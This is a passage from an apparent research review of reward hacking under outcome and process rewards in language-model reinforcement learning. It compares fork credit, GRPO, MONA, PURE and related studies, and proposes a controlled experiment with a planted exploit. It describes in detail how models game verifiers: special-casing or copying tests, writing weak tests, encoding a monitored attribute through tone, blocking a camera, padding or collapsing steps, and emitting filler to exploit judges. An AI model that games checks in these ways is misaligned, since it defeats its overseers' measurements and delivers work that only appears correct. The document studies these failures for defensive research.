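Forking only from failed attempts can widen an exploit's lead over honest fixes. Suppose honest fixes pass 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, the two kinds of problem are equally common, and nearly all attempts are honest. If a trainer samples one attempt per problem and forks only from failures, 90% of the forks come from hard problems. The honest pass rate at the forks is then 18%, down from 50% overall, and the exploit's lead grows from 45 points to 77. Choosing forks with a large spread of advantages has a similar effect.

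*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write programs for GPUs, reports reward hacking on hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation or called it as a fallback. When honest attempts fail, such copies are probably the only responses with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalization increases their weight. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half the group succeeds. The project switched to a stronger starting model, but that model also found shortcuts, so the format checks had to be tightened.

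**Truncated horizons.** An agent might write weak tests and then code that passes them. If the trainer forks only at the code and leaves the shared prefix, which contains the tests, out of the update, the update neither rewards nor penalizes the weak tests. If the trainer instead forked before the tests and ran each branch to the end, it would reward them again.

A comparison that uses information the verifier lacks can favour the honest branch. If a second check catches special-casing with probability $c$ and cancels the reward, the exploit's average reward is $0.95(1-c)$. This falls below the honest branch's average once $c$ exceeds 47%, as long as the check never cancels the reward for an honest pass.

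In two studies from 2026, new information about cheating improved training results. In *hacktrace* (2026), a penalty based on detecting reward hacking raised the share of held-out attempts that were honest and passed a hidden check from 3–6% under plain GRPO to 16–17%. With a much smaller penalty weight, the share was only 6%. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a signal from the model's internal representations to reduce the advantages of responses that take shortcuts. This substantially reduced hacking in two Qwen3 models while their coding performance recovered.

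### What localization can improve

Localized credit can still reduce unwanted behaviour that does not cause the reward. GRPO also reinforces the unnecessary searches and filler in successful responses, and this effect averages out only over many samples.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, divide tool-using responses into segments, such as writing a query, extracting information from the result and giving the answer. They credit each segment with the change in a value network's prediction, so a search that adds nothing gets almost no credit. On questions the model could answer from memory, their 7-billion-parameter model used tools 53% less often than one trained with PPO and was 9.8 points more accurate. But the PPO baseline already had a separate value for every token, so the result does not compare localized credit with whole-response credit. Unnecessary searching is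 also more a waste of compute than a form of reward hacking.

Localized rewards might also keep training from reinforcing wrong steps in responses that happen to reach the right answer, like the flawed solutions that Uesato and colleagues found. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) proposes comparing sibling branches for this purpose. In the museum problem, fork credit penalizes the wrong subtraction even if the chain ends with the right answer. But if the next line is "134 ÷ 2 = 62", this second error raises the chance of success from 0.10 to about 1 and receives a credit of +0.90.

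Localized credit could also help people find exploits. *BRIAR* (2026) proves that once the value of a prefix is close to 0 or 1, later steps can carry little credit. In the coding example, special-casing raises the chance of passing from 0.545 to 0.95, so that step gets most of the credit and an auditor knows where to look. An insightful honest step would raise the chance just as much, so someone still has to read the code before the trainer penalizes the step.

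### Feedback that ignores later outcomes

Localizing credit determines which tokens the update changes. How much of the future the reward includes is a separate choice, and including less can remove schemes in which one step sets up a reward that is received at a later step.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, makes two changes to training. It trains each action only on its own immediate reward, so rewards for later actions don't affect its training. It also adds an approval score based on how useful an overseer predicts the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but training reinforces only plans that look good to the overseer.

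They tested the method against ordinary reinforcement learning with the same step rewards in three settings:

- In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests and then code. A language model checked whether the tests were correct but ignored how much they covered. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and code that passed them but did badly on good held-out tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the held-out score was higher.
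- In a loan task, the model summarized an application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The correct decisions in the data depended on nationality, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary training produced summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect the decisions.
- In a grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole in front of a camera. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent did not.

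In a further experiment on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the episode after each summary, and the resulting reward became the summary's approval score. This is close to fork credit with a fixed continuation policy. The hacking returned, as the summaries again began to convey nationality through their tone and the frozen model used that signal in its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step feedback that depends on observed outcomes, which excludes both fork credit and labels made from continuations.

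MONA gives up some capability. In the loan task, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, while ordinary training scored higher by cheating. In other tasks, MONA could also miss good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

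MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as writing code that returns the expected outputs of known tests, as in the special-casing example. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they thought its drawbacks were too great given the risks at the time. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

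### When the step scores become the target

Fork credit uses no learned step scorer that the model could exploit, and padding receives no credit because its advantage is zero. The protection against padding disappears if the trainer keeps only the positive credits. In the counting problem, writing 42 immediately receives +0.10. Writing 41 and then correcting it receives −0.10 + 0.20, which is the same total. If the trainer drops the −0.10, the corrected mistake receives twice as much credit as the direct answer.

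Learned step scores have no such built-in protection. Rahman and colleagues, whose explaining reward model produced good training results, also documented three ways in which models exploited their rewards:

- **Appended solutions.** Models attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model judged the added problem, and training rewards rose to the maximum within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened when the reward was a single verdict on the whole response, and a strict answer format prevented it.
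- **Step inflation.** One reward gave 60% of its weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of correct steps. Models split simple calculations into many lines, and one problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. For the museum chain, which has one wrong step out of four, this reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. Splitting the multiplication into 16 correct lines would raise it to 0.38, although the answer would still be wrong.
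- **Single-step answers.** Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps. Models responded by putting the entire solution into one step.

Yet Rahman and colleagues got their highest accuracy from a form of localized credit that applied positive credit only to steps the PRM marked correct and negative credit only to steps it marked wrong. Accuracy averaged 44.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when every token received the credit from the verdict. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM missed more errors in long solutions, so most steps kept their credit and selecting steps this way had little effect.

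For agents, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. One language model scored every turn, and a different set of checks and judges scored the final edit. The process reward either kept its initial weight or faded to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50:

| Training | Overall score | Score on the longest tasks | Runs cut off | Tool calls per run |
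|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| Fading process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent looked at more images and reasoned longer, which the turn judge scored highly, but it often ran out of budget before delivering anything. Fading out the process reward kept much of its early benefit. The longest tasks gained most, though the evaluation included only 26 of them. On the other three task types, the fading reward did about as well as the outcome reward alone.

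Reward hacking also depends on how the training algorithm combines step scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding them up causes much of the hacking. Suppose a PRM gives three lines of general planning +0.5 each and a wrong calculation −1. The total is +0.5, and a fourth planning line raises it to +1. PURE, the method the paper proposes, uses the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the wrong calculation gets −1 and later steps get 0, so adding planning lines does not help.

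With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training on the worst step's score gave 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers, but it also led to reward hacking from step 270. The model learned to write "Thank you" or nothing, because the PRM's score for each line could not depend on whether a solution followed.

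Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Almost all of the gain came from one of the five benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. In a run with doubled process rewards, however, training collapsed despite the final-answer checks. The verifier accepted long, repetitive responses that happened to have the right answer, and the collapse came within five updates of their first appearance.

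*VeriGate* (2026) limits the PRM's role in another way, using its step scores only when the verifier provides no learning signal. When a comparison run used the PRM as the main reward, PRM scores rose quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. With *VeriGate*'s rule, PRM scores and correctness rose together.

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 abandoned PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists their reasons: steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes hacking of a reward model for helpfulness, so hacking occurred outside step scores too. Fork credit avoids a learned judge, but the trainer still has to decide what counts as a step.

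Process rewards work when they are accurate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a software policy allows or blocks an action. They could compute exactly which features of a case determined the decision. Rewarding the model for citing those features raised its true score on unseen policies from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Under a flawed reward that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Its measured reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Both rewards judged the same kind of explanation, so the difference came from whether the reward detected padding.

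### An experiment with a planted exploit

No published experiment appears to compare reward hacking under fork credit and under GRPO with the same verifier. The continuation-based approval in *MONA* comes closest, but it uses two-step episodes and a frozen continuation policy. The trailer-editing study leaves GiGPO's comparison of shared states for future work.

A direct test could use programming problems with visible tests that the agent can read. The researchers would adjust the problems until honest solutions pass about half the time and solutions that special-case the tests pass about 95% of the time. The starting model should already use this exploit occasionally. If it does so in 2% of responses, about 15% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one example. A second set of problems should have an exploit that takes two steps, such as writing weak tests and then passing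 them. A third set should have no loophole, to measure any loss of capability.

The following six training methods would separate the effects of sampling, localization and extra information:

| Training | Expected hacking if fork credit only redistributes reward |
|---|---|
| GRPO on separate responses | Baseline |
| GRPO scores on branched responses | About the same |
| Fork credit at randomly chosen steps | About the same |
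| Fork credit only from failed responses | More |
| GRPO with audits, penalty on the whole response | Less |
| Fork credit with the same audits, penalty on the exploit step | Less, perhaps with less damage to honest work |

The first four use only the visible tests. The last two audit the same share of accepted responses, so the difference between them measures the benefit of localizing a penalty.

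Researchers should give each method the same number of generated tokens, including continuations that the trainer discards, and report running time. They should compare hacking rates at equal visible pass rates as well as at equal compute, because a method that learns faster will probably find the exploit sooner.

Hidden tests would measure correctness, but a program can fail them without special-casing the visible tests. To identify special-casing, the researchers could change the inputs in the visible tests and look for programs that pass only the original versions, then read a sample of the code. These checks must be separate from the audits used in training and must not be used to choose checkpoints.

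The results should show hacks both as a share of all attempts and as a share of accepted responses. If hacks rise from 10% to 15% of attempts while honest passes rise from 20% to 60%, the hacked share of accepted responses falls from 33% to 20%, even though the agent cheats more often.

Reward hacking can start late, so it needs to be measured throughout training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often a panel of stronger judges unanimously rejects something the training verifier has newly credited. With a weak verifier on medical questions, that rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

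The test also needs several training runs per method. With seven pairs of runs, *hacktrace* estimated that two penalties differed by 4.7 points in honest passes, but the interval, from −1.9 to +11.4, included zero. If final hacking rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 20-point difference with 80% probability takes about nine runs per method.
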